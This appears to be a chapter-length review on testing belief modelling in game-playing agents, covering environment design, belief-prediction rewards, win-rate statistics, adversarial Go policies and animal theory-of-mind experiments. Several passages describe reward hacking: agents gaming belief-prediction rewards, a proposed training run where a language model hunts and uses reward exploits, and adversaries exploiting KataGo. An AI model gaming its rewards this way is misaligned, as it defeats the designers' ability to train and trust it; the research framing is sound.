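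Asking for an agent that works well with strangers can make a difference even if no strangers take part in training. Chirra and colleagues asked language models to write Overcooked programs that would score highly either with a copy of themselves or with independently written partners. In both cases the models could test a program only with itself. When asked for high self-play scores, stronger models achieved them, but their programs also had a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers. When asked for compatibility, stronger models wrote programs that did better with strangers. In some runs, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners on its own initiative to check whether its program depended on a convention that only its copies would follow.

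### Levels that a program chooses

Designers can automate the mix of rounds with unsupervised environment design, in which a second program, called the adversary, generates the training levels. The adversary usually looks for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. Looking for low scores would work less well because the adversary could then generate impossible levels, on which regret is zero.

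The two-box game shows how this works. A learner that takes the large food with probability $p$ in every round has a regret of $p$ when the rival is right, since it earns $1-p$ and could have earned 1. When the rival is mistaken, its regret is $2(1-p)$. The adversary responds to a learner that always takes the small food by generating only mistaken rivals, and to one that always takes the large food by generating only rivals that are right. If a share $q$ of the rivals are mistaken, the learner's average regret is

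$$(1-q)\,p+2q\,(1-p)=2q+(1-3q)\,p.$$

The learner can't reduce this by changing $p$ when $q=1/3$, so the two programs balance at the same share the earlier calculation gave. To do better, the learner has to tell the rounds apart.

If a learner follows the screen rule, the adversary would generate transparent screens, where that rule has a regret of 1. It can do so only if the designer has made transparent screens possible. It also has to estimate the best possible score, often from a second agent's results. If the second agent also follows the screen rule, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary has no incentive to generate transparent screens.

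Another problem arises when some regret is unavoidable. In a round where the learner cannot see whether the screen is transparent, no policy can guarantee a regret below 2/3. An adversary that maximises regret would keep generating such rounds and neglect others where the learner's regret is lower, say 0.5, but could still be reduced. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that learning stalls in this way. Their method, ReMiDi, continues to improve the agent on the remaining levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes regret as a remedy for a related failure, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

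### Paying agents to predict beliefs

All the measures so far change the game and leave the agent to discover belief modelling. A designer can also reward it directly. Oguntola and colleagues gave each agent's network a layer that states its beliefs about the game, trained on the correct answers, and a further output that predicts the beliefs of the other agents. The agent then receives its normal reward plus

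$$-\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{CE}\left(B_i,\,b^{(i)}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of agents, $b^{(i)}$ is what agent $i$ believes, $B_i$ is the prediction of that belief, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this reward. CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of error that grows as the prediction gets worse.

The method was tested in a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The good agents receive information that points to the target and try to stay close to it without revealing which landmark it is. An adversary has to work out the target from their movements.

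| Who earned a reward for predicting beliefs | Good agents' score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The good agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Each side did better when it earned the extra reward, and the good agents sometimes swapped landmarks, which could well mislead the adversary. Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary because they come from one simple game and five training runs per condition. The scores also don't show whether an agent's predictions were right when another agent was mistaken.

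An agent can earn this reward without getting better at predicting. Even with a perfect prediction, the cross-entropy only falls to the entropy of the other agent's belief, which is 0.69 if that agent thinks both landmarks are equally likely and 0.33 if it is 90% sure of one. An agent can therefore increase its reward by making others more certain, whether they are right or wrong. The easiest way may be to let everyone see the truth, because the agent can then predict the others' beliefs by copying its own. Oguntola and colleagues partly intend this, since they want agents to seek situations in which others' beliefs are predictable. In a game of deception, however, this incentive can conflict with the task.

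The timing of the reward creates another loophole. The extra reward is never positive, so each additional moment of play can lower the agent's total, and the game ends when the adversary reaches a landmark. Adversaries trained with this extra reward went to a landmark more quickly. They may have understood the good agents better or just learned to end the penalties sooner.

In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for changing their partners' beliefs instead of predicting them. Each agent first estimates its own cards, then calculates what its partner can infer about its hand from the hints and the visible cards. A hint earns extra reward if it brings this estimated belief closer to the partner's true hand. Since Hanabi allows only true hints, an agent can't earn the reward by lying, as the crewmates in Among Us could.

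| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent (Rainbow) | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| With an estimate of its own cards | 21.55 | 19.78 | 17.40 | 18.87 |
| With an estimate of its partners' beliefs as well | 21.43 | 19.76 | 19.13 | 18.49 |

The estimate of partners' beliefs clearly helped only in the four-player game. Fuchs and colleagues report that agents given the nested beliefs without the extra reward did no better than the standard agent, so the reward for useful hints probably mattered more than the belief estimate as an input. Agents did best when this reward had a weight of 2, and their scores fell sharply when the weight was above 10. Fuchs and colleagues suspect that agents with these high weights used all their hint tokens to reveal each other's cards and neglected to play them. The belief estimate also covers only the literal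 content of a hint, so it misses whatever a partner infers by convention.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried both a training loss and a reward in an early version of their Yōkai study. Their ToMTrack agent had to predict the colour of every card as a side task and received a clearer description of the previous action. It won 48.3% of its games with both additions, 31.2% without the side task and 41.2% without the clearer description. Neither addition improved performance on its own. Even with both, the agent never won by ending a game early, which is where most of the points are, so better card predictions had not led to bolder play.

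When the researchers turned the same prediction error into a reward, loosely following Oguntola and colleagues, the agents barely learned to play. A training loss improves the predictions directly, whereas a reward also changes how the agent plays, and it may learn to reach situations that are easy to predict instead of ones that win the game. The Yōkai agents predicted cards, not their partners' beliefs, so this result is not a fair test of Oguntola and colleagues' idea, and even a perfect score on ToMTrack's side task would not show that an agent knew what its partner believed.

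### Looking for shortcuts before training

Designers can find many shortcuts with little effort by testing limited players before the main training run. A blind player receives no observations, a memoryless player sees only the present moment, and a scripted player follows a rule written by the designer. If any of them scores close to the best possible result, the game doesn't require the ability that player lacks. Blind agents revealed shortcuts in the original StarCraft battles, and short programs revealed them in the story datasets.

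Scripted players can test only shortcuts that the designer has thought of. If the agent is a language model, it can help look for others in a separate training run. The designer instructs it to search for unintended exploits, use any it finds, and write a fixed label with an explanation each time. Reinforcement learning makes the successful exploits more common, and the labels make them easy to find. The designer checks which ones are real, and can also add reward for each real exploit and subtract a little for false alarms. The designer then closes the gaps and repeats the run until no new exploits turn up. After that, a fresh copy of the model trains with normal instructions.

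This method has only been tested informally. It should work best for exploits that a model has to reason out, because the model can explain those. A habit that increases reward without deliberate reasoning, or that the model had before training, may never be labelled. For example, crewmates that drift into writing blank lines might not describe this as an exploit. For agents without language, the nearest equivalent is to train an exploiter against a finished policy and see how the exploiter wins.

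The checklist below applies these checks to a two-box game with four kinds of round. In a third of the rounds, a swap happens behind an opaque screen and the rival never finds out. The other rounds are split equally between no swap, a swap behind a transparent screen, and a swap behind an opaque screen followed by a helper showing the rival the boxes.

1. **Set the ceiling.** Write a player that is told what the rival believes. It averages 1.33.
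2. **Remove observations and memory.** A blind player averages 0.67 at best. So does a memoryless player that sees only the boxes at the moment of choosing. Neither a fixed habit nor a glance at the food is enough.
3. **Script the visible cues.** Taking the large food after any swap averages 0.89, and taking it only after a swap behind an opaque screen averages 1.11. Both fall short of the ceiling.
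4. **Combine the cues.** A rule that also checks for the helper averages 1.33. It matches the ceiling, so a high score in this game would still not prove belief modelling.
5. **Hold something back.** Keep at least one way for the rival to learn of the swap out of training, such as a mirror behind the screen, along with some of the rivals.
6. **Search for exploits, then start again.** Run the exploit hunt, fix what it finds and repeat the earlier steps, because every fix changes the game and may open a new gap.

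## How much of a win is luck or other players' mistakes?

The scores in that checklist are exact because they come from arithmetic, but a trained agent's score can only be estimated by having it play. Much of a high estimate may be due to luck or opponents' mistakes, so a tester has to account for both before treating a win as evidence of what the agent has learned.

### How many games are enough?

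Suppose an agent wins 33 of 60 rounds of a game that two equally good players would each win half the time. Its win rate is 55%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true win rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 42% to 67%. The agent could be much better than its opponent or somewhat worse.

The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many. To tell a true win rate $p$ from 50%, a tester needs about

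$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

games. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference between equal players to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| True win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 50 |

Only a fraction of the rounds played matter for belief modelling. In the two-box game with a tenth of the rounds swapped, 100 rounds contain about ten false-belief trials. An agent that flips a coin in those ten has a 5.5% chance (56/1,024) of choosing correctly at least eight times and about a 1% chance (11/1,024) of doing so at least nine times.

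A pass mark of eight is too lenient when researchers test many agents, as they often do. If 20 agents all flip coins, the chance that at least one of them reaches eight is 68%. A pass mark of nine is too strict, because an agent that chooses correctly 80% of the time would pass only 38% of the time. More trials solve both problems. With 40 false-belief trials and a pass mark of 28, a coin-flipping agent passes 0.8% of the time, and the agent that is right 80% of the time passes 96% of the time. Collecting those 40 trials takes about 400 ordinary rounds of play, or far fewer if the tester swaps the boxes more often.

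### Removing luck from poker results

Poker shows how expensive it can be to rely on numbers alone. In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, offer a way to learn more from each hand. Their method works as follows:

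1. Before looking at the results, choose a function that estimates how much each situation is worth to the agent. The estimates can come from a program playing against itself.
2. For each card dealt, work out the average estimate over all the cards that could have come, and subtract the estimate for the card that did come. Add the difference to the agent's result. A lucky card thus lowers the result and an unlucky one raises it.
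3. Do the same for the agent's own random choices. If its strategy was to raise 30% of the time and it happened to raise, the correction removes the luck of that choice.
4. Consider the other cards the agent could have been holding. The opponent could not see them and would have acted the same way, so average the outcome over all these hands, giving more weight to those with which the agent would probably have played as it did.

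A made-up example shows the effect of the second step. The last card is good for the agent a quarter of the time. The estimated value is +30 chips after a good card and −10 after a bad one, which averages zero. Suppose the agent wins 34 chips after a good card and loses 8 after a bad one. Subtracting the estimates gives corrected results of 34 − 30 = 4 and −8 + 10 = 2. The average is 2.5 chips per hand with or without the correction, but the two outcomes now differ by 2 chips instead of 42.

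Burch and colleagues prove that the corrections average zero no matter how poor the estimates are, so bad estimates leave more noise in the results but do not favour either player. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation of the results by 18%, and the full method reduced it by 68%. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the full method needs about a tenth as many hands as using uncorrected results.

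Correcting for luck can reverse the apparent result of a match. The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five human players and lost an average of 0.070 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.088. After correction with AIVAT, the result was an average gain of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025.

The guarantee holds only if the tester fixes the value function in advance. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, fitted value functions to the Pluribus data after the fact. With one function, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other functions, they could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that any given player had won, and also that the same player had lost.

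Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the value function's estimate is less certain. This reduced the number of hands needed by 43% compared with weighting all hands equally, and by about 27% compared with using plain chip counts. They had trained the value function on little data, so the equally weighted estimates were noisier than chip counts.

### Rating agents in a game full of luck

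AIVAT needs the agent's exact probabilities, which testers don't always have. The alternative is to play a very large number of games. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) did this with the card game Exploding Kittens. In the two-player version, the deck contains one Exploding Kitten, and a player who draws it without a Defuse card loses at once. Other cards let players skip a draw, peek at the deck or force extra turns on the opponent. Ananda Kumar trained agents by self-play in ten runs and evaluated them over 1.33 million games.

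The winner of the final playoff beat all 19 other agents but won only 54.5% of its games. It lost about one game in ten to an opponent that chose its moves at random. The first player won 63.4% of games between trained agents, so two equal agents could look very different if one always moved first. Ananda Kumar therefore had the agents alternate who moved first.

Even with 500 games per pair, a tournament of 50 agents produced no single correct ranking. The agent that won the most games overall (58.5%) ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent but 37% against its hardest. Another agent won fewer games (57.0%) but beat 47 of its 49 opponents.

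In 15% of the possible trios among the top 20 agents, the first agent beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Some of these circles are probably noise, since three equally strong agents would form one a quarter of the time by chance. But in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by a statistically significant margin. If all the agents were equally strong, chance would produce only about five such pairs.

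The choice of opponents changed the ranking even more. One training recipe required agents to keep playing fixed opponents as well as copies of themselves. Two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, won 7.3% of their games against these agents, compared with 14.8% against agents trained the same way without that rule. But in the playoff against other trained agents, the agents trained with the rule had an average rank of 17.7 out of 20. Ananda Kumar used only one random seed per recipe, so part of the difference between recipes may be luck. He recommends reporting a rating, a record of opponents beaten and results against outsiders.

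The trained agents' large lead over the language models also depended on those models rarely making the strongest move in the game. That move is to play an Attack card while already owing turns, which passes all the owed turns to the opponent and adds two more. Trained agents did this with 31.9% of their Attack cards, Gemma with 3.7% and Qwen with 0.6%, although the language models' instructions stated the rule. More games would measure the agents' lead more precisely, but would not show how much of it came from such missed moves.

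### When opponents break the rules

Some opponents can't produce a legal move. The MindGames competition at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, received 944 submissions from 76 teams, and its public record covers 29,571 games. *MINDGAMES*, the organisers' report, examines what the rankings measured. After an open first stage, the teams' frozen entries competed in a final stage of four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate find secret words. The other two were a three-player prisoner's dilemma and Secret Mafia, a six-player hidden-role game.

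| Game | Games in the final stage | Games with an error | What followed an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | Two in a row lost the game |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | The program replaced it with "cooperate" |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | An illegal clue ended the game |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | Two invalid votes in a row removed the player; the program corrected invalid Doctor or Detective moves |

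The zero for the prisoner's dilemma is partly due to the replacement rule, which counted an agent as cooperating when its output made no sense. An opponent could therefore profit by defecting against that agent.

In Secret Mafia, the top agent in the division for small models won 73% of its 130 games. It made errors in only 4 games, but its opponents made errors in 129, and the remaining game had no errors. An opponent's forfeit ended 61 games. If the agent won all 61, it won only 34 of the other 69, or 49%. Half of all Secret Mafia games had no errors, but almost all of this agent's games had at least one because its opponents were unusually unreliable. One opponent made errors in 111 of its own 132 games.

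Games cut short by an error lasted under three turns on average, whereas a normal game lasts 8 to 12. Most therefore ended before the players had said enough to reveal much about anyone's role. The organisers conclude that high-ranked agents benefited mainly from surviving while others failed. They propose two warning signs that a ranking reflects opponents' failures rather than strategic skill:

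- More than about 30% of games contain an error.
- The median game that ends early does so before half the expected length.

Secret Mafia showed both. The thresholds are only a rule of thumb, because the organisers derived them from the same four games.

Opponents' habits can also mislead agents that never break a rule. The RLGaming team fine-tuned a small model on games played by rule-based programs, reinforcement-learning agents, and larger language models. In Colonel Blotto, the team's agents learned to counter certain opponents' troop allocations. In the prisoner's dilemma, they tended to defect constantly, and the small model won 1.9% of 257 games.

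This habit can fail under the game's rules. Each player chooses separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two, using the usual payoffs, and only the player with the highest total after five rounds wins. Suppose a constant defector meets two players who always cooperate with each other but stop cooperating with the defector after the first round. The defector earns 10 points in the first round and 2 in each of the next four, for a total of 18. The other two each earn 3 points in the first round and 4 in each of the next four, for a total of 19. Against two players who always cooperated, the defector would have won by a wide margin.

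### How a poor player can beat a superhuman one

Even superhuman opponents can make mistakes that a weak player can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They kept KataGo fixed and rewarded each adversary for winning against it. While planning its moves, an adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

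The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but lost all 1,000 games once the researchers added a rule against premature passing. They then trained a second adversary against this protected version.

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, with KataGo searching enough to play well above the level of the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

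Yet both adversaries lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. The adversaries' near-perfect records show a weakness in KataGo but almost nothing about how well they play Go. The second trap was simple enough for a Go expert on the research team to learn from the game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

The adversary could exploit KataGo's mistaken estimate that it was winning without representing that estimate. It learned from wins and losses, and it predicted KataGo's moves, not KataGo's estimate of who was ahead. An observer could still describe this trap as planting a false belief.

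KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trap was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games with a variation on the same trap.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable attacks were again versions of the ring trap. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular traps without correcting the general misjudgement behind them.

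### What to report beside a win rate

A win rate from enough games, with seats and roles balanced, is good evidence of how an agent does against the opponents it met, but it does not measure how the agent would do against others. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock averages 0.6 points per round against opponents who play scissors 80% of the time and paper 20%, while choosing at random averages zero. Rock scores better against these opponents even though always playing it has the highest possible exploitability and choosing at random has the lowest.

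Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go, but a trained adversary gives a lower bound. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and both players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is zero. KataGo averages 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946 against an adversary that wins 97.3% of games, so its exploitability at that search setting is at least about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Training imposters against the crewmates in Among Us provided a similar check. In cooperative games, cross-play can show whether an agent depends on familiar partners.

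A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better adversary might still succeed. A tester should therefore report how long the adversary trained and whether it could consult the victim's network. After the first defence, KataGo looked safe based on its record against the old adversary, until a retrained adversary beat it.

The share of error-free games should also be reported, because opponents' errors can inflate an agent's score however sound its play is, and exploitability covers only the agent's own weaknesses. The MindGames organisers recommend listing error-free games separately, along with forfeits by the agent and by its opponents. Discarding the other games may not solve the problem, though. The top small-model agent in Secret Mafia had only one error-free game, and even when more games remain, they may involve unusually easy roles or opponents.

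A better remedy is to test against reliable opponents from the start. The organisers have released a fixed set of strong entries with low error rates. Their schedule has 96 games of Secret Mafia, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 30 games of Colonel Blotto, which gives a margin of about 18.

A game can contain serious mistakes and still count as error-free, because only breaking a rule counts as an error. In Secret Mafia, some mafia agents revealed their roles when their private reasoning leaked into their public messages. A villager could then win by reading those messages, without working out what anyone believed.

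## Which behavioural tests separate belief modelling from behaviour rules?

Animal psychologists were trying to tell belief modelling from behaviour rules long before anyone trained agents on social games. They could not ask a chimpanzee what it thought a rival knew, so they had to infer the answer from its choices. Sceptics kept finding simpler rules that led to the same choices.

### Food that a dominant chimpanzee cannot see

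A dominant chimpanzee takes almost any food it can see and reach. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) let a dominant and a subordinate compete for two pieces of food, one of which was sometimes visible only to the subordinate. Subordinates often got that piece. They might just have been taking whatever the dominant left alone, so in some trials the researchers gave the subordinate a small head start and made it choose before they released the dominant. Subordinates still preferred the food the dominant could not see, according to a later summary by Hare and colleagues (2006).

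In a follow-up study, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) varied what the dominant had seen earlier. A person hid food behind one of two barriers while the dominant's door was open or closed, and sometimes moved the food later. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) reports that subordinates seemed more likely to get the food if the dominant had missed the hiding or the move. They also did better if they competed against a different dominant that had not watched.

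Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, replied that a rule about visible behaviour explains all of these choices. The rule is to avoid food if this dominant was present and facing it when the food reached its current place. A chimpanzee that thinks "he saw the food" must first have noticed that the dominant was facing it, and that fact is enough to predict what the dominant will do. They wrote that "Control will chase control with no end in sight", because a better control condition only changes which visible fact the rule has to include.

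Heyes also suggests that a dominant that knows where the food is probably heads for it faster, which may discourage the subordinate. The dominant's knowledge would then affect the result without the subordinate having to represent it. Povinelli's group also had difficulty reproducing the findings, although *Vicarious representation*, a paper proposing a new theory of social cognition, reports a later replication with adequate controls.

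An older experiment by Povinelli's group, which Heyes also describes, shows why a learner's first test trials matter. Chimpanzees watched one trainer stay in the room while food went into one of four cups, and a second trainer come in afterwards. Each trainer then pointed at a cup, and two of the chimpanzees learned to trust the one who had been present. Next, both trainers stayed in the room, but one had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees preferred the trainer without the bag, but a later analysis showed that they had chosen at chance level in the first five. They had probably learned a new rule about bags during the test rather than applied an understanding of seeing.

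### The goggles test

Povinelli and Vonk proposed a different kind of experiment, adapted from a suggestion Heyes made in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998). A chimpanzee first plays with two buckets. She can't see with the red one over her head, but she can with the blue one. She then meets people wearing the buckets and can beg one of them for food. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she has apparently used her own experience to work out who can see her.

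This test only works if the bucket colours are arbitrary and the chimpanzee has never watched anyone else wear the buckets, since watching could teach her that people in blue buckets respond to begging. Povinelli's own earlier experiments with buckets and blindfolds failed the second condition, because the animals had had plenty of chances to learn how people behave with covered faces.

Psychologists have since run several versions of this "goggles test". In one described by Karg and colleagues (2015), infants tried on either opaque blindfolds or trick blindfolds that they could see through. The infants then watched a blindfolded adult turn towards an object, and those who had worn opaque blindfolds followed her gaze less. In similar tests by Karg and colleagues, chimpanzees used their own experience when competing with a person for food, but not when following a person's gaze. Dogs failed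 a comparable test, as the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* indicates.

Later experimenters added a false belief to the test. Some great apes learned from their own experience that a barrier was opaque, and others learned that it was see-through. They then watched a person stand behind the barrier while an object moved. Only the apes that had learned that the barrier was opaque looked towards where the person would wrongly expect the object to be.

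The philosopher Robert Lurz argued that a chimpanzee could pass even the goggles test by following a behaviour rule. When she wears the blue bucket, she may learn only that it leaves a clear line between her eyes and the things around her, which is a fact about geometry rather than experience. She can then conclude that someone else wearing the blue bucket also has a clear line to her, and apply a rule she already had, to beg from people who have one.

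Another philosopher, Marta Halina, replied that the sceptics' problem arises for any theory about something unobservable, in physics as well as psychology. Every such theory has a rival that keeps only the observable regularities. Researchers can therefore have evidence for mindreading without first refuting every conceivable behaviour rule.

Halina's argument is more useful to a tester because it shifts attention from all possible rules to the ones somebody has written down, but it doesn't strengthen the existing evidence. Twenty years after his book *Folk Physics for Apes*, Povinelli wrote that his optimism about settling such questions by experiment required "considerable dampening". *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, who took part in the original experiments, as concluding that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad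 sense but probably do not understand false beliefs. They reached that conclusion before the false-belief experiments with apes.

### A simulated jay with no theory of mind

Scrub jays bury food for later. If another bird watches, a jay often digs the food up again once it is alone and hides it somewhere else, as if it knew what the other bird had learned. Elske van der Vaart, Rineke Verbrugge and Charlotte Hemelrijk showed in 2012 that this behaviour could have a different cause. They programmed a "virtual bird" that cannot represent mental states. Its urge to hide food grows with stress, which rises when another bird is watching, especially a dominant one, and when it fails to find food where it looks. In simulations of two experiments, the virtual bird moved its food in much the same pattern as real jays, depending on whether another bird had watched, how dominant that bird was and how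 close the food was to that bird.

If stress drives the behaviour, as the model proposes, stressed jays should hide more food in general. James Thom and Nicola Clayton tested this on live birds in 2013 and found no evidence for it, although their jays tended to move food that another bird had watched them hide. This result counts against stress as the explanation but does not rule out other behaviour rules.

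### The chimpanzee task for trained agents

In the reinforcement-learning version by Labash and colleagues, a subordinate agent learned to eat only the food outside a dominant's field of view. This version is open to the same objection as the original. It is also simpler, with one piece of food and no barriers. The dominant takes no actions, and the program imposes the penalty for eating food the dominant can see, so the learner has no behaviour to predict, let alone a belief to model.

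Labash and colleagues tested the agents in every permitted starting position, and training drew its starting positions from the same set. The set had more than 20,000 positions, so the agents had probably not memorised each one, but the tests included no kind of situation that was new to them.

They also gave some agents a map-like view of the world and others a view centred on themselves. When a network only had to state whether the dominant could see the food, it reached over 90% accuracy after four passes through the data with the map, compared with about 83% after twenty with the self-centred view. When the agents had to walk to the food, only those with a self-centred view and self-centred movements learned the task well. A tester who saw only the walking agents might conclude that the map users could not take another's perspective, when their difficulty was more likely in steering.

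Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) built a later version with false beliefs, called *Standoff*. Two treats, one large and one small, go into two of five boxes and may then change places. An opponent gets whatever is in the box it chooses, but its view is sometimes blocked. It can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which makes nine combinations. Michelson and colleagues used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning to train a network to name the best box from each sequence of events.

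Some of these trials distinguish ignorance from false belief. Suppose the large treat goes into box A while the opponent's view is blocked, and the small treat goes into box B in full view. The treats then swap places while the opponent's view is blocked again. The opponent has never seen the large treat, so a player following the rule "take the large treat if the opponent doesn't know about it" would go to box B. But the opponent will also go to box B, because it expects the small treat there, so the player should take the small treat from box A.

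Networks trained on all kinds of trial reached at least 97% accuracy. Others trained on all the trials that had no opponent, but the only opponents they met knew where both treats were, and they did not generalise to ignorant or mistaken opponents. In general, networks did almost perfectly on unfamiliar trials if the right choice was a treat of the same size as in training, and poorly otherwise, apparently because they had learned which treat to take without learning why.

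This test was harsh, because a network that has met only well-informed opponents has no evidence of what an ignorant one will do. In a follow-up, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda therefore added some ignorant opponents to training and held back the mistaken ones. They also split the player into parts, such as one that registers what the opponent sees and one that works out what the opponent believes. The player was always right when every part was written by hand. They then replaced one part at a time with a small neural network.

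The part that forms the opponent's beliefs handled the mistaken opponents after this training. The part that detects whether the opponent's view is blocked did worst. After training on simpler trials, it was 40–52% accurate on the held-out ones, compared with 20% for random choice. Michelson and colleagues also tried a machine counterpart of the goggles test. They made the player use the same network for its own point of view and the opponent's, so that what it learned from its own experience would also apply to the opponent. This did not reliably improve generalisation.

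*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) separates two kinds of novelty, new agents and new combinations of false beliefs, that a single held-out test would mix. Its model learned to predict 15 agents under eight patterns of belief. The tests covered new agents with familiar patterns, familiar agents with new combinations, and new agents with new combinations. If scores fall only for familiar agents with new combinations, unfamiliar preferences cannot be the reason.

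### A test procedure for the two-box game

These experiments suggest a procedure that works for any game in which the tester controls what the other players see:

1. Write down the simplest behaviour rule that earns as much as belief modelling in the training rounds.
2. Find a situation where this rule and belief modelling lead to different choices.
3. Keep that situation out of training, but make sure the agent has had the experience it needs to understand it.
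4. Stop the agent from learning, present the situation, and compare its choice with both predictions.
5. If the choice fits belief modelling, look for a better rule that fits everything so far, and repeat.

Suppose the learner in the two-box game trains with a rival, both in ordinary rounds and in rounds where a swap happens behind an opaque grey screen. It also plays some rounds alone, sitting behind either a red screen, which blocks its view, or a blue one, which it can see through. Both coloured screens look solid from the front. A helper sometimes tells the learner about swaps it has missed, and the helper is always right. During training, the learner never meets a rival that sits behind a coloured screen or talks to the helper.

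The first rule to test is the screen rule, under which the agent takes the large food after a swap behind any screen. Under a better rule, the agent checks the line of sight and takes the large food only if the screen blocked the rival's view of the swap. Under a still better rule, the agent assumes that the rival will go wherever it last saw the large food. All three rules match belief modelling in training, but not in the test rounds.

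| Round | Screen rule | Line-of-sight rule | Last-seen rule | Belief modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One swap, grey screen (in training) | Large | Large | Large | Large |
| One swap, red screen | Large | Large | Large | Large |
| One swap, blue screen | Large | Small | Small | Small |
| Two swaps behind the grey screen, so the food is back where it started | Large | Large | Small | Small |
| No swap, but the helper wrongly tells the rival there was one | Small | Small | Small | Large |

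The rival sees the swap behind the blue screen. After two swaps, the rival has missed everything but is right by luck. In the last round, it has seen everything but trusts the helper, so it goes to the box with the small food.

A learner that always chooses the small food would also pass the blue-screen and double-swap rounds. So the tester should pair each of these rounds with one where the large food is the right choice, such as a single swap behind the red screen, and count a pass only if the learner gets both right. A learner that chooses at random passes a quarter of these pairs, and the number of pairs needed can be calculated as before.

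An agent with memory can still adapt from one round to the next after its network is frozen. To prevent this, the tester can clear its memory between rounds or hide the outcomes. Otherwise, only the agent's first encounter with each situation counts as evidence, as the experiment with the chimpanzees and the bag showed.

A learner may fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Trials in which the two treats swapped twice and ended up where they began were among the hardest in *Standoff* for networks trained with opponents. But networks trained without an opponent also had trouble when the treats swapped with each other, so part of the difficulty was probably keeping track of the food. Running the same swaps without a rival would show how much of the difficulty comes from tracking the food.

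### Language models that predict better than they play

With a language model, the tester can also ask what another player believes or will do, then compare the answer with the model's play. Riemer and colleagues call predicting others literal theory of mind and adapting to them functional theory of mind. To compare the two, they calculated how a model would have scored if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction. In Rock, Paper, Scissors against a fixed opponent, Llama-2 70B Chat fell 0.857 points per round short of the best possible score, but would have fallen only 0.119 short if it had played those replies. Most of the loss therefore came from not using what it could predict.

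They also propose measuring how much a task rewards adaptation by playing the best policy against one partner with another partner drawn at random, then comparing its score with that of the best reply. In this game, paper is the best reply to a player who always chooses rock. Compared with the best reply to each opponent, paper scores the same against another such player, 1 point less per round against one who always chooses paper, and 2 points less against one who always chooses scissors, for an average loss of 1. The measure cannot separate belief modelling from habit tracking, since these opponents have no beliefs.

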